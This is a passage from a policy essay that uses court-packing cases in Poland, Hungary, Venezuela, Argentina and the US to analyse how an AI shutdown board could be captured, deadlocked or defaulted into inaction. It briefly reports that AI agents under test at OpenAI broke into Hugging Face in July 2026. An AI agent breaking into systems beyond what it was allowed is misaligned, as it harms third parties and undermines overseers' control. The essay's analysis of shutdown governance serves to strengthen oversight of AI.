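In May 2021 it ruled unanimously for the company on this point. The Sejm had elected Muszyński to a seat that was already filled, breaking the basic rule on which Sejm may elect a judge. The Polish government accepted that the company had no procedure for challenging his election in the Polish courts. The European judges based their reading of the constitution on the tribunal's rulings of 2015 and 2016. Szydło's refusal to publish two of those rulings had limited their effect in Poland, but it did not stop an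 outside court from relying on them.

Muszyński's participation breached the company's right, whether or not his vote affected the outcome. One irregularly appointed judge can therefore make a five-member panel unlawful under the Convention, even if the other four were properly appointed. Anyone who loses before such a panel has grounds for a complaint abroad, even if the ruling is sound, which makes capture less useful to a government that wants its court's rulings to carry authority.

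The remedy was small by comparison. Poland had to pay the company 3,418 euros in costs. The European judges refused to award compensation for the turf because they could not know what a properly composed panel would have decided. They also did not remove Muszyński from the tribunal. Verfassungsblog's *What Should and What Will Happen After Xero Flor* (2021) described the judgment as the first by an international body on the tribunal's irregular composition. The judgment came more than four years after the disputed judges had begun hearing cases.

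In November 2021 the tribunal responded with a ruling in a case that Ziobro had brought. It held that the Convention's guarantee of a fair trial was incompatible with the Polish constitution insofar as it applied to the tribunal or let the European court review the election of the tribunal's judges. A captured court could give the government a legal reason to disregard the finding that the court's own membership was unlawful.

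### Steps that other people perform

A veto body needs someone to swear in its members, publish its decisions, schedule its cases and enforce its orders, and whoever performs one of these steps can refuse to do it. The body's own presiding member often schedules its cases, so a faction may need to capture only that post to control the schedule.

Withholding a required step can be easier than adding seats or removing members. Without any new law, Duda could decline to hear a judge's oath and Szydło could leave a judgment unpublished, and each could present inaction as caution about whether someone else had followed the rules. Inaction is also hard for a court to correct. The tribunal needed only a ruling to annul a law, and it annulled several aimed at it, but it could not seat a judge unless Duda acted. Every delay also favoured the government, because a law stays in force until the tribunal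 strikes it down.

Anyone who controls a required step in the appointment process can use these tactics. In 2026 a centrist majority trying to repair the tribunal elected new judges, and President Karol Nawrocki refused to receive their oath. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes how a group of them entered the building anyway on 30 October, and how one of them announced that the tribunal's president was suspended for obstructing its work. A month earlier, Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026) had reported criminal charges over access to the building.

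## When changing a body's membership is legitimate, and what undoing capture involves

Politicians who repair a captured court often use the same methods as those who captured it. In 2026 Hungary's new governing party removed constitutional judges by setting a retirement age, and a group of newly elected Polish judges suspended the president of the Constitutional Tribunal. These steps alone do not show whether a court is being repaired or captured again.

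Ordinary turnover is the easiest change to judge. A government that fills vacancies as they arise, under existing rules, has done nothing irregular, even if it ends up with a friendly court, as Roosevelt did by 1941. Reform and repair are harder to judge because both can depart from those rules for a good reason.

### Five reasons for changing a court

Kosař and Šipulová accept that court packing is sometimes legitimate. They find that general principles don't help much in deciding when, because supporters and opponents of the same plan both appeal to democracy, the rule of law and judicial independence. They instead borrow from just war theory, which judges the reasons for going to war separately from how armies fight. A government needs an acceptable reason to change a court and must make the change in an acceptable way. Riskier changes should follow stricter procedures.

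Kosař and Šipulová list five reasons that governments commonly give for changing a court's membership. The first is a transition to democracy, when the sitting judges served a dictatorship, and the second is widespread corruption among judges. The third is earlier illegitimate packing. Here they want the response to be proportionate or to have a "paired effect", which presumably means that it should undo the particular change that prompted it. The fourth is the need to rebalance an unrepresentative court, and here they look for support from several parties or review of the plan by several institutions. The fifth is efficiency.

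Efficiency is probably the easiest of these to misuse. Roosevelt and some of Chávez's supporters cited overworked judges, but the number of new seats did not match the backlog in either case. A government with a real caseload problem could let its opponents help choose the new judges, or delay the appointments until after the next election, and still add capacity to the court. A government that refuses to do either is probably seeking control of the court.

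### Daly's criteria and the risk of repetition

*"Good" Court-Packing?* (Daly 2022) places court-packing plans on a scale of legitimacy, drawing mainly on the histories of Turkey and Argentina. According to Dixon's *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, Daly considers how democratic the country is, the reformers' stated purpose, their alternatives, how they adopt the change, and how likely a later government is to repeat it. The alternatives include term limits for judges and letting the legislature override rulings, both of which disrupt a court less than adding seats does.

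Dixon considers repetition perhaps the most important of the five. If each new government answers the last one's appointments with its own, people stop seeing the court as independent, and it may grow too large to sit as a single bench. Daly and Dixon both regard reformers' declarations that their change is a one-off as "cheap talk", since they do not bind anyone later. Daly would instead require unusually broad public debate before the change.

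This requirement for agreement may be hardest to meet where court packing is most needed. *Court-Packing and Democratic Context*, a reply to Daly on the IACL-AIDC Blog, asks how democrats who must pack a court to stop an authoritarian party could get that party's agreement. It also notes that all of Daly's good examples come from countries leaving authoritarian rule.

Dixon has the opposite worry, that the requirement is too easy to fake. Would-be authoritarians can also hold consultations and talk about restoring democracy, and once packing is an accepted tool, they will use it more effectively than democrats. Chávez's supporters, for example, described their 2004 law as "un-packing" the tribunal. The UnPopulist's *The Unfortunate Necessity of Court Packing to Stop America's Authoritarian Drift* accepts every standard complaint against packing but argues that a smaller harm is sometimes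 needed to avoid a bigger one.

Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri (2023), in *Court-packing and democratic decay*, argue that court packing's effect on democracy depends partly on the packers' goals. That is plausible, but those goals are hard to establish in advance. It is easier to check whether a reform gives its sponsors control of the new appointments, and whether they would accept the same rule if their opponents were about to use it.

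### Merrick Garland and Amy Coney Barrett

Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, and President Barack Obama nominated Merrick Garland to replace him. The Republican leader of the Senate, Mitch McConnell, refused to hold a hearing, saying that voters should first choose a new president that November. Trump won and filled the seat. When Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, the Senate confirmed Barrett just over five weeks later, eight days before the next election.

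The Senate's refusal to consider Garland in 2016 and its confirmation of Barrett in 2020 both followed the written rules, since the Constitution lets the Senate withhold its consent and sets no deadline. Whether either was irregular depends on whether there was a convention against confirming a justice in an election year without support from both parties, which is disputed. If there was, the Senate was right to make Garland wait and wrong to confirm Barrett. Republicans replied that the cases differed because the president's opponents controlled the Senate in 2016 but not in 2020. That distinction is coherent, but a convention that applies only when the president's opponents control the Senate adds little to the power to refuse that the Senate already has.

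Neither case clearly created a new majority. Blocking Garland prevented one, which makes it more like court-hoarding. Barrett's arrival widened the conservative majority from 5–4 to 6–3, which counts as packing only if a majority that no longer needs Chief Justice John Roberts's vote is a new one.

The risk that court packing will be repeated is a more useful consideration than its definition. Many Democrats responded to the two decisions by calling for a larger Court. President Joe Biden appointed a 36-member commission to study reform, but its December 2021 report did not propose a solution.

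### Vetting judges after a dictatorship

After 1989, several post-communist countries screened judges for their work with the old regime (lustration) and removed some of them. According to Kosař and Šipulová, hardly anyone questioned the purges' legitimacy, and scholars more often complained that they were too narrow. That agreement is only modest evidence that the purges were legitimate, because the people with the most reason to object had just lost power.

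A better argument for vetting is that it can examine each judge's own conduct. Hungary removed judges by lowering the retirement age, regardless of what they had done. Individual vetting gives a judge a specific accusation to answer, and an outside court can later check whether the evidence supported it.

Vetting can still stop a court from working. In 2016 Albania's parliament voted unanimously to re-examine every judge and prosecutor for unexplained wealth, criminal contacts and professional competence. Constitutional judges failed the vetting or resigned faster than the country could replace them, so the Constitutional Court lacked a quorum from 2018 until late 2020.

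### Argentina's changing Supreme Court

Between 1958 and 2006, Argentina twice enlarged its Supreme Court and twice cut it back to five seats. The constitution lets Congress set the number of seats by ordinary law, so any government with a majority there could reverse the previous government's change.

Argentina's 2006 law cutting its Supreme Court back to five seats comes closest to a legitimate repair. It removed the four seats that President Carlos Menem had added in 1990. Seven justices were in office when Congress passed it, and none had to leave, because the court would shrink as they died or retired. President Néstor Kirchner also gave up the chance to fill two vacancies.

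But Kirchner had less to lose than this suggests. He had pressed to impeach justices from Menem's majority, and by 2005 three had resigned and the Senate had removed two. Kirchner had chosen four of the seven who remained. Abolishing the empty seats prevented his successor from filling them with justices who could outvote Kirchner's appointees.

The cut did not end the cycle either. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner had sponsored the cut as a senator, but in September 2022, when she was vice-president and in conflict with the court, her allies in the Senate voted to enlarge the court to 15 judges. The lower house never passed the bill. Her support for the largest enlargement of all bears out Daly's doubts about promises that a change will happen only once.

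### Poland's attempts at repair since 2023

The coalition that Donald Tusk led into office in December 2023 could pass ordinary laws but could not override a presidential veto. An override takes three-fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if all 460 members vote, and the coalition had won 248 seats. It also lacked the two-thirds majority needed to end the judges' terms by amending the constitution.

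The president can also send a bill to the Constitutional Tribunal before signing it. Duda did this in October 2024 with two bills to reform the tribunal itself, which left the captured court to decide on its own reform. He could therefore stop the reform without using his veto.

Tusk's coalition turned to steps it could take alone. It refused to publish the tribunal's rulings, as Szydło had done in 2016, and at first left vacancies unfilled. By November 2026, 85 rulings had gone unpublished, according to Notes From Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026).

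The government said that the three disputed judges, their successors and the flawed choice of two tribunal presidents had tainted the whole tribunal. European courts supported this view. After the *Xero Flor* judgment on panels with a disputed judge, the EU's Court of Justice held in December 2025 that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of irregularities in the appointment of the three judges and of Przyłębska as its president. But the European courts could not remove the tribunal's members or choose their replacements. Law and Justice maintained that a government has no right to choose which rulings to recognise.

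The coalition began filling the vacancies in March 2026, and by September it had elected eight judges, a majority of the 15 seats. President Nawrocki swore in only three. As Szczerbiak (2026) explains in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, the government treated the president's role as ceremonial and arranged for the other five to take their oath in parliament. Nawrocki insisted that they had to take it in front of him, so his refusal decided whether the coalition's judges had eight votes or three. The tribunal's 2015 ruling against Duda's refusals applies equally to Nawrocki's.

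One of the five, Maciej Berek, was harder to defend as a neutral replacement because he had until recently been a minister and was known as Tusk's "right-hand man" (Notes From Poland, *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge*, 2026). The government's supporters answered that he had been more of a legal expert than a politician. His appointment may have been lawful, but it weakened the coalition's claim that it was restoring an independent court.

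When the five new judges entered the building on 30 October, one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, took charge under a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head. She suspended the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy. The judges then met to approve decisions. Critics said this required two-thirds of the tribunal's members, or ten of 15, but only eight attended. The judges' supporters excluded the two suspended leaders and the last disputed judge from the count, which left 12 members and made eight the required two-thirds.

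This calculation is correct only if the suspensions were valid, which depends on whether Korwin-Piotrowska was a judge despite not having taken an oath before Nawrocki. Law and Justice had also benefited from a doubtful count. In December 2016, only six judges took part in the vote that made Przyłębska a candidate for president, according to Rzeczpospolita's *10 lat temu Przyłębską na prezes TK wybrało tylko 6 sędziów* (2026).

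Święczkowski and his allies called the events a coup, a description that Schultz and Krzyżanowska reject in *Halloween at the Constitutional Tribunal* (2026). The government argued in its defence that Święczkowski had paralysed the tribunal by keeping out properly elected judges. The problem was real. Korwin-Piotrowska said that the tribunal had not decided any constitutional complaints from citizens in 2026 (Rzeczpospolita, *Rok 2026 bez wyroków TK ze skarg konstytucyjnych*, 2026). But that does not show that judges whose own status was in dispute could suspend the person disputing it.

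On 18 November the Supreme Court sided with Nawrocki. It held that only judges who had taken the oath in the president's presence could issue valid rulings, and that rulings took effect even if the government did not publish them. The justice minister dismissed the resolution because unlawfully appointed judges had adopted it. A week later the new leadership extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months, which he also refused to recognise (Notes From Poland, *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice*, 2026).

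In early December the tribunal's eight new judges were still in control and had started on the backlog. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK* (2026), they voted on 4 December to assign pending cases to judges alphabetically. This would make it harder for a tribunal president to pick favourable panels, as critics accused Przyłębska of doing. But a ruling from those panels may bind only the institutions that accept the judges, the danger Szczerbiak calls legal dualism.

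### Hungary after the 2026 election

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won two-thirds of parliament, enough to amend the constitution on its own. In July it passed an amendment restoring the age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. Four judges left under that limit on 1 September, including the court's president, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor under Orbán.

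In July parliament elected the law professor Pál Sonnevend to the court by 138 votes to six, with Orbán's alliance boycotting the vote. The alliance objected that the court was still considering a case about the departure of one of its judges, Csaba Hende (RTL, *Sonnevend Pált választotta alkotmánybírónak a parlament*, 2026). In September parliament elected five more judges, all Tisza nominees, by 137 votes to six (infoGyőr, 2026). Four replaced the judges who had reached the age limit, and the fifth was to fill a seat due to fall vacant in November at the end of a 12-year term.

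The six new judges need the votes of at least two of the other nine to win a vote of the full 15-member court, and all nine joined while Orbán governed. The members also had to choose a new president and vice-president, as Sereg (2026) notes in *Pillanatokon belül teljesen átrendeződik az Alkotmánybíróság*.

Hungary's repair meets some of the tests better than Poland's. Parliament used a lawful procedure, reversed a specific change that Orbán's party had made, and gave the new judges nine-year terms instead of twelve. But it applied the age limit to sitting judges within weeks, and one party nominated all five judges elected in September. Tisza would have given up some of its advantage by restoring a nomination rule that required agreement between parties, but the repair would have been easier to distinguish from a new capture. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting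 Down the Roots*, called the removals perilous but necessary.

### When tenure protects a bad board

In June, before the amendment passed, Polt answered Magyar's calls for his removal by arguing that judges' security of tenure guarantees their independence (Sereg 2026, *Polt Péter*). *Közjogi méltatlanságok* (2026), an opinion piece in Népszava, replied that as chief prosecutor Polt had blocked cases against Orbán's circle, and that the country could not restore the rule of law with such people in office.

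Tenure protects whoever holds a seat, including someone a faction put there. Kosař and Šipulová give this as a reason why packing is hard to reverse, and it is a serious objection to protecting the members of any veto body. A shutdown board whose members nobody can dismiss might spend years ignoring serious dangers or halting safe systems without good reason.

Members need protection from the people they check, but they do not need to stay forever. Staggered fixed terms remove bad members without anyone having to decide who is bad. In Poland, ordinary vacancies gave Tusk's coalition a majority of the tribunal's seats to fill within three years of taking office. The coalition could have had that majority without dismissing any judges if the president had been unable to stop new judges from taking the oath. Members who commit serious misconduct can be removed sooner, provided that the people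 who remove them do not also choose their successors.

Waiting for terms to end still leaves a bad board in charge of a fast-changing technology, and nine years would be a long time to wait. Shorter terms would shorten the wait, but they would also let whoever controls appointments replace a good board sooner. They are therefore safer where the company or government that the board can stop does not choose the board's members alone.

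## Which protections have kept courts independent

To judge whether written rules help protect courts, researchers have to look at countries where governments left the courts alone as well as countries where the rules failed. Venezuela and Hungary are both failures. Venezuela's constitution required a two-thirds vote to remove a Supreme Tribunal justice, and Chávez's coalition got around that requirement with an ordinary law. Hungary's constitution set the size of its Constitutional Court, and Orbán's alliance amended it. On their own, such cases suggest that written rules merely reflect a balance of power, and protect a veto body only until someone is strong enough to change or ignore them.

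### Written rules and independence in practice

*Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) compared, across countries, the independence that the law promises judges (*de jure*) with how freely judges decide in practice (*de facto*). It found that the rules on selecting and removing judges were the only written protections that increased independence in practice.

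These rules worked in combination. If a government controls appointments, it can fill each vacancy with an ally, whom a strong removal rule then protects. A strong appointment rule is also of limited use if the government can dismiss any judge it dislikes.

Written rules had the strongest effect in authoritarian regimes and where other institutions could check the executive. It makes sense that checks on the executive help, because someone has to be able to object when the government breaks a rule. The result for authoritarian regimes is harder to explain. Perhaps written rules add less in democracies because courts there already have other protections, such as competitive elections.

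An average across countries is a poor guide to whether a rule will hold against a particular government. De facto independence is also hard to measure, because a court that always sides with the government may be captured or may agree with it.

### What happens to judges when constitutions change

In Latin America, more judges have tended to leave in the years when countries strengthened their courts, even though effective written protections should make judges' positions safer. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán (2026), in *The paradox of judicial reforms in Latin America*, followed 3,994 justices who served on supreme courts and constitutional tribunals between 1900 and 2021. They estimated each justice's chance of leaving in a given year, allowing for coups, changes of government, the level of democracy, years of service and which president or party had appointed the justice.

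A constitutional reform counted as strengthening a court if it lengthened terms, granted judicial review, fixed the number of seats or involved more institutions in appointments. Reforms that did the opposite counted as weakening it.

| Constitutional reform that year | Estimated chance that a justice leaves |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Strengthens the court in one respect | 18% |
| Strengthens the court in three respects | 26% |
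| Weakens the court in one respect | 22% |
| Weakens the court in three respects | 43% |

Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán explain this by comparing a government's options. It can obey the sitting judges, purge them openly, or pass a reform and accept the court that results. Strengthening a hostile court would normally work against the government. But if the reform also replaces the judges, the government gets a powerful court that agrees with it and suffers less political damage than it would from a purge.

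Of the 54 strengthening reforms in the data, 19 also weakened the court in some way. The Dominican Republic's 1963 constitution is an unusually explicit example. It promised judges secure tenure, but only after the National Assembly had conducted "a purge of the current judges". President Juan Bosch, the country's first democratically elected leader after three decades of dictatorship, appointed a new bench in April. A coup removed him and his judges in September.

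A justice can leave without the court losing its independence, and some turnover may be desirable after a dictatorship. The study also leaves out changes made by ordinary law, such as those to the size of Argentina's court. A political crisis could also cause both a new constitution and the judges' departures. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola had already tried to address that problem in *Judicial Instability and Endogenous Constitutional Change* (2014), using data from 18 countries between 1904 and 2010. They applied a two-stage model designed to account for hidden shared causes and still found that constitutional change increased turnover. Such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check, but the finding makes it less likely that a shared cause explains the link.

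### Why governments tolerate courts

Governments that could attack a court often don't. According to insurance theory, which Versteeg associates with the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, they hold back because they fear losing office. An independent court obstructs a party in government but protects it in opposition. Suppose the court does the party one unit of harm in each term it governs and gives it two units of benefit in each term it spends in opposition. The party is then better off with the court if its chance of losing the next election is above one in three.

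The theory also implies that courts are most at risk from governments that expect to stay in power, or intend to make sure they do. A court also has to protect whoever is out of office, because otherwise the opposition has no reason to spare it when they return to power.

In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, Boston, Carlson and colleagues use a game-theoretic model to argue that competition inside a legislature can also make a court more independent in practice, because courts fill the gap when the legislature is ineffective. A closely divided legislature should also find it harder to pass a law against a court.

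Insurance is an imperfect protection because a party can insure itself by appointing allies instead of keeping the court neutral. Civic Platform's early election of Polish judges in October 2015 fits this pattern. Political competition gave the party a reason to want a friendly court as well as an independent one.

Public support can protect a court too. Versteeg describes research on the high courts of 18 EU countries, which found that courts build lasting support by satisfying different groups in turn. South Africa's Constitutional Court did this early on by striking down apartheid-era laws and laws passed by the African National Congress. Versteeg also credits public protest with helping Israel's Supreme Court resist some recent attempts to curb it, although that struggle continues. Venezuela's judges had little such support when Chávez took office.

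### Taylor's model and the decline of Venezuela's court

*The Limits of Judicial Independence* (Taylor 2014) models how a court can lose its independence without any change in the written rules. The two actors are a government and a high court that follows the preferences of its median justice. Each cares about policy and about how much established law has to change to achieve it. The court will usually accept less legal change for a given policy gain than the government will, so the two can want the same policies and still clash over how much to change the law.

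A government tolerates a court when obeying it would do the government less political damage than overriding it. Resistance in the legislature is part of the damage from an override. That damage can shrink because the president becomes more popular or the opposition collapses, and the court then has less room to disagree, even though its formal powers are the same. Roosevelt faced serious political damage in 1937 because his own party split over his court-packing plan.

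Taylor applies the model to Venezuela between 1998 and 2010. It helps explain why justices chosen by Chávez's supporters still ruled against him. It also draws attention to pressure on judges that doesn't involve changing the rules. In 2009, for example, the authorities arrested a lower-court judge, María Lourdes Afiuni, after she freed an opponent of Chávez. Other judges noticed the arrest, which required no change to the law on tenure.

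But Taylor illustrates the model with Venezuela and does not test it. It is hard to tell how much a government would lose by overriding a court except by seeing whether it does, so the model could be made to fit almost any outcome. Venezuela is also an imperfect example of informal decline, because its written rules changed in 2004.

The worst damage may have come before those changes. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025) date it to 1999, when the assembly drafting the new constitution declared a judicial emergency and a commission gained the power to evaluate judges. Jurists across the political spectrum applauded the declaration at the time, according to World Politics Review's *Venezuela's Other Crisis*. The same constitution introduced the two-thirds votes to appoint and remove justices, so Venezuela was adopting strong protections while it removed judges.

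Garoupa and colleagues used the synthetic control method to estimate how Venezuela's annual expert ratings would have changed without the overhaul. Using ratings from 1960 to 2021, they weighted other Ibero-American countries so that their combined ratings followed Venezuela's before 1999, then used the combined ratings for later years as the estimate. Venezuela's actual ratings quickly fell below the estimate and stayed there, and the result held across many changes to the set of comparison countries. Garoupa and colleagues conclude that the 2004 law entrenched a collapse that had already begun.

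That conclusion is probably too strong for the Supreme Tribunal, which was still ruling against Chávez in 2002 and 2004. Knowledge of later events may also influence how experts rate past years. Some of the ratings measure purges and court packing directly, so a fall in those ratings is partly a record of what the government did.

### The problem of comparing stable and unstable countries

Stability may lead countries with secure courts to adopt good rules, rather than result from those rules. Parties that expect to alternate in power have a reason both to write strong protections and to respect them. Courts in these countries might be just as safe without the written protections.

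The same problem affects Melton and Ginsburg's result for authoritarian regimes. An autocrat who grants judges protection may already want a credible court. The rules could therefore be associated with independence under autocrats without causing it, even though one might expect them to matter least there if they only reflected existing stability. Versteeg cites the argument that the wish to attract foreign investors led President Anwar Sadat to create an independent constitutional court in Egypt, and also led the government to obey the court's rulings for a long time.

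Judicial instability can also persist. Pérez-Liñán and Castagnola, in *The Legacies of Judicial Instability in Latin America*, describe a pattern of "serial replacement", in which one upheaval makes the next more likely. A country with a history of purges may keep having them under almost any rules. A lack of attacks on judges doesn't prove that the rules work, either. Taylor quotes the political scientist John Ferejohn's warning that impeachments of American judges may be rare partly because judges avoid controversial decisions.

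Comparing two courts in one country avoids much of this problem. Poland's Law and Justice party added seats to the Supreme Court but not to the Constitutional Tribunal, whose size was fixed by the constitution. The same party was in power in both cases, so the country's stability cannot explain the difference. The rule changed the party's tactics but did not keep the tribunal independent.

Kosař and Šipulová's *How to Fight Court-Packing* (2020) examines formal and informal safeguards against expanding courts, emptying them and swapping their judges. It finds that formal institutions are rarely enough to fend off an attempt. Their *Decay or Erosion?* (2023) adds that informal practices heavily affect both direct attacks on courts and slower decline. On Taylor's account, a written rule is one of several things that help deter a government from overriding a court. The rule can delay a government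 or force it to break the law openly, but it depends on other people to penalize the breach.

### Which tactics each protection stops

| Protection | Tactic it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Size fixed in a text that is hard to amend | Adding or abolishing seats | Removing members or leaving seats empty |
| Several appointing authorities | One faction filling all the seats | One authority blocking appointments |
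| Staggered terms | Winning a majority of seats at one election | Gradual capture by a faction that stays in power |
| Removal only for cause, by an outside body | Dismissing members for their decisions | Adding seats, cutting the retirement age, pressing members to resign |
| Changes that bind future members only | Aiming new age limits or eligibility rules at sitting members | Changing how future vacancies are filled |
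| Outside court with interim powers | Replacing members before a final ruling | Adding seats, or refusing to comply |

Georgia's constitution allowed no more than nine justices on the state supreme court, which had seven. According to Versteeg, a constitutional amendment to raise the number to thirteen stalled in the 2007–2008 session, and in 2016 legislators settled for nine by ordinary law. The limit kept them from going above nine without an amendment, but an exact number in the constitution would also have kept them from adding those two seats.

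Fixing a court's size can also lead politicians to target sitting judges. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán found that justices left more often where the constitution fixed the number of seats, and they suggest that politicians who can't outnumber hostile judges try to replace them. The correlation may have other causes, but it is a reason to pair a fixed size with strong protection against removal.

Involving several authorities in appointments can help protect courts against both added seats and purges, because a faction gains little from creating or emptying seats if it cannot choose who fills them. A joint procedure requires more than one authority to agree on each appointment, as when a president nominates and a senate confirms. A quota system may offer less protection, because each authority fills its own share of the seats and can send its own partisans. In the Latin American data, quotas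 were associated with more departures, while a role for the president, congress or a judicial council was associated with fewer.

Hungary's old nomination committee required agreement between parties, which worked until one alliance gained the power to change the rule. Requiring several bodies to approve an appointment also gives more people the power to block it, as the US Senate did with Merrick Garland. A few Latin American constitutions have instead let sitting justices nominate their colleagues. This limits politicians' influence, but a captured court could then keep nominating its allies.

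Staggered terms spread court appointments over several elections. In Honduras, by contrast, justices served four-year terms that coincided with the president's until 2001, so each new president had a whole court to replace. Staggering also gives an impatient government some vacancies to wait for, whereas life tenure may leave it facing the same opposing judges indefinitely. Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán found fewer departures under life tenure, but partly because those judges have no terms that expire. Staggering can't stop a party that keeps winning elections from filling the court, especially if a bare majority elects the judges, as in Poland.

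Judges who can be removed only for cause also need a fair removal procedure. International standards that Human Rights Watch cites give an accused judge the right to a fair hearing and allow removal only for incapacity or behaviour that makes the judge unfit for office. The people who apply the standard should also have nothing to gain from the vacancy. In El Salvador, the same legislative majority dismissed five judges and chose their successors in one night.

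Argentina shows that tenure can offer judges little protection when politicians use informal pressure or ignore the rule. Its constitution gives Supreme Court justices life tenure, yet most of the court was forced out on seven occasions between 1947 and 1983. Tenure rules also cannot stop judges from resigning. When Menem enlarged the court in 1990, Justice Jorge Bacqué resigned in protest, which gave Menem another seat to fill.

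Applying changes only to future members removes much of the incentive to pass them. Argentina's 2006 reduction worked this way, shrinking the court only as justices left. But this protection also discourages useful reforms. *Court Reform for Progressives* suggests that reforms with distant benefits may need to be packaged with some immediate benefits, but Castagnola and Pérez-Liñán found purges concealed in such packages.

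A new appointment rule can let a government capture a court even if it spares the sitting members. Hungary's 2010 change to the nomination committee affected only future vacancies, but it would still have given Orbán's alliance a majority eventually. Delaying a new appointment rule until after the next election would offer more protection, if the rule's sponsors could not repeal the delay.

Domestic courts depend on the government to carry out rulings against it, and an outside court can partly make up for this weakness. The EU's Court of Justice did so in Poland with an interim order that came early enough to reinstate the retired judges, whereas its ruling on Hungary came too late. Such a court needs authority over the government before the dispute starts. In 2004 the Organization of American States needed Venezuela's consent to open the inquiry that Human Rights Watch wanted.

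## How voting rules and defaults change the result for a shutdown board

Adding seats, removing members or leaving vacancies could change a shutdown board's decisions, much as these tactics changed court decisions. Whether a tactic works depends on how many votes a stop needs and on the default, which is what happens if the board makes no decision.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts mostly hear disputes in public and publish their reasons, but a shutdown board may meet in private and never reveal that it considered a shutdown. Analysts could estimate how Hungary's new constitutional judges voted because the dissents were public. If a board publishes nothing, outsiders may not notice that it has been captured.

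Courts also hear evidence from opposing sides, whereas a board may have only the company's account. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI laws and policies and found that in almost all of them, the regulated firm supplies the knowledge behind a decision to stop. Aviation and rail regulators rely on firms too, but they have independent investigators and compulsory incident reports to check what firms tell them. A company may also lack the facts itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents, and a board that relied on OpenAI for information would have learned no sooner.

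Courts also usually have more time than a shutdown board. The EU's Court of Justice took 17 days to grant its interim order on Poland's judges, which is fast for a court. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to take one of them down, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. A court that rules late can still give a judge her seat back, but stopping an AI system late cannot recall messages it has sent or reverse everything it has done.

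A faction may therefore not need lasting control of a shutdown board. Controlling a court benefits a faction over many cases, but a company that wants to release one model may only need the board to be unable to act that week. A resignation or a missed meeting could be enough.

### What happens when the board makes no decision

When a board is empty or deadlocked, a system that runs unless the board stops it will keep running, while a system that needs the board's approval to run will have to wait.

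The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has worked under both defaults at once. It has five seats, needs three members present and decides by a majority of those present. In February 2017, two seats were already empty when a third commissioner resigned, leaving it one short of a quorum. The Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017) reports that the commission could not approve new gas pipelines and that almost 60 major projects were pending. But certain changes to energy rates could take effect automatically if the commission did nothing, which could have helped the companies that wanted them and left opponents no chance to appeal.

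FERC prevented the second problem on the day it lost its quorum by giving its staff the power to suspend rate filings while it still had three members, as its *Commission Delegates Authority to Staff in Absence of Quorum* (2017) explains. The delegation could last no more than 14 days after the quorum returned. A shutdown board could likewise let its staff pause a system when the board lacks a quorum, but it would have to delegate that power in advance, and the staff would also need protection from the company.

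On a full board where everyone votes, the default need not matter. Requiring three of five votes to stop a system gives the same result as requiring three of five to approve it, because either rule lets three members keep it from running. The results differ only when someone is missing or abstains:

| Votes on a board of five | Runs unless three vote to stop it | Runs only if three approve it |
|---|---|---|
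| 3 for stopping, 2 for running | Stops | Waits |
| 2 for stopping, 3 for running | Runs | Runs |
| 2 for stopping, 2 for running, one seat empty | Runs | Waits |
| All seats empty | Runs | Waits |

If an AI system keeps running unless the board votes to stop it, vacancies on the board help a company that wants to keep its system running. If the system needs the board's approval to run, vacancies hurt that company. A competitor or an official who wants the system halted has the opposite interest. The effect of a quorum rule also depends on the default. Poland's quorum of 13 helped the government only because its laws applied by default. If each law had first needed the Constitutional Tribunal's approval, the same quorum would have held up the government's own programme.

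The default also determines who gains from missing information. If a system needs the board's approval to run, members can withhold their votes until the company answers their questions. But if the system runs unless the board votes to stop it, members need enough evidence to justify acting, so the company gains by answering slowly.

People are also reluctant to order a shutdown. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* points out that the costs of a shutdown fall on particular people, such as employees, shareholders and customers, while the benefits are uncertain and spread across everyone. Those in charge can always find a reason to wait for more evidence, until they have to decide in a hurry. Requiring the board's approval to run the system would not end the pressure on the board, but delay would no longer favour the company.

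Approval can also be temporary. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. Perez notes that this reverses the default, but its value depends on who decides on renewal and what evidence they have. A missing approval need not switch everything off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips that enforce rules set under an international agreement, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. A board could have a similar fallback, such as letting a system keep its existing users but not take on new ones or gain new abilities.

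### How many members can block a stop

Suppose a system runs by default and a board of five can stop it. If stopping it takes *k* votes, any 6 − *k* members can block a stop. Blocking takes three members when *k* is 3, two when *k* is 4, and one when *k* is 5. A faction that wants to keep the system running therefore has to win over fewer members as *k* rises, and needs only a minority of the board when *k* is 4 or 5. Members can also block a stop by staying away, because the rule counts only votes in favour.

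North Dakota's constitution bars the state's five-member Supreme Court from striking down a state law "unless at least four of the members of the court so decide". In the court's November 2025 decision in *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley*, which quotes this rule, three justices found the state's near-total abortion ban unconstitutional and two did not, so the ban survived.

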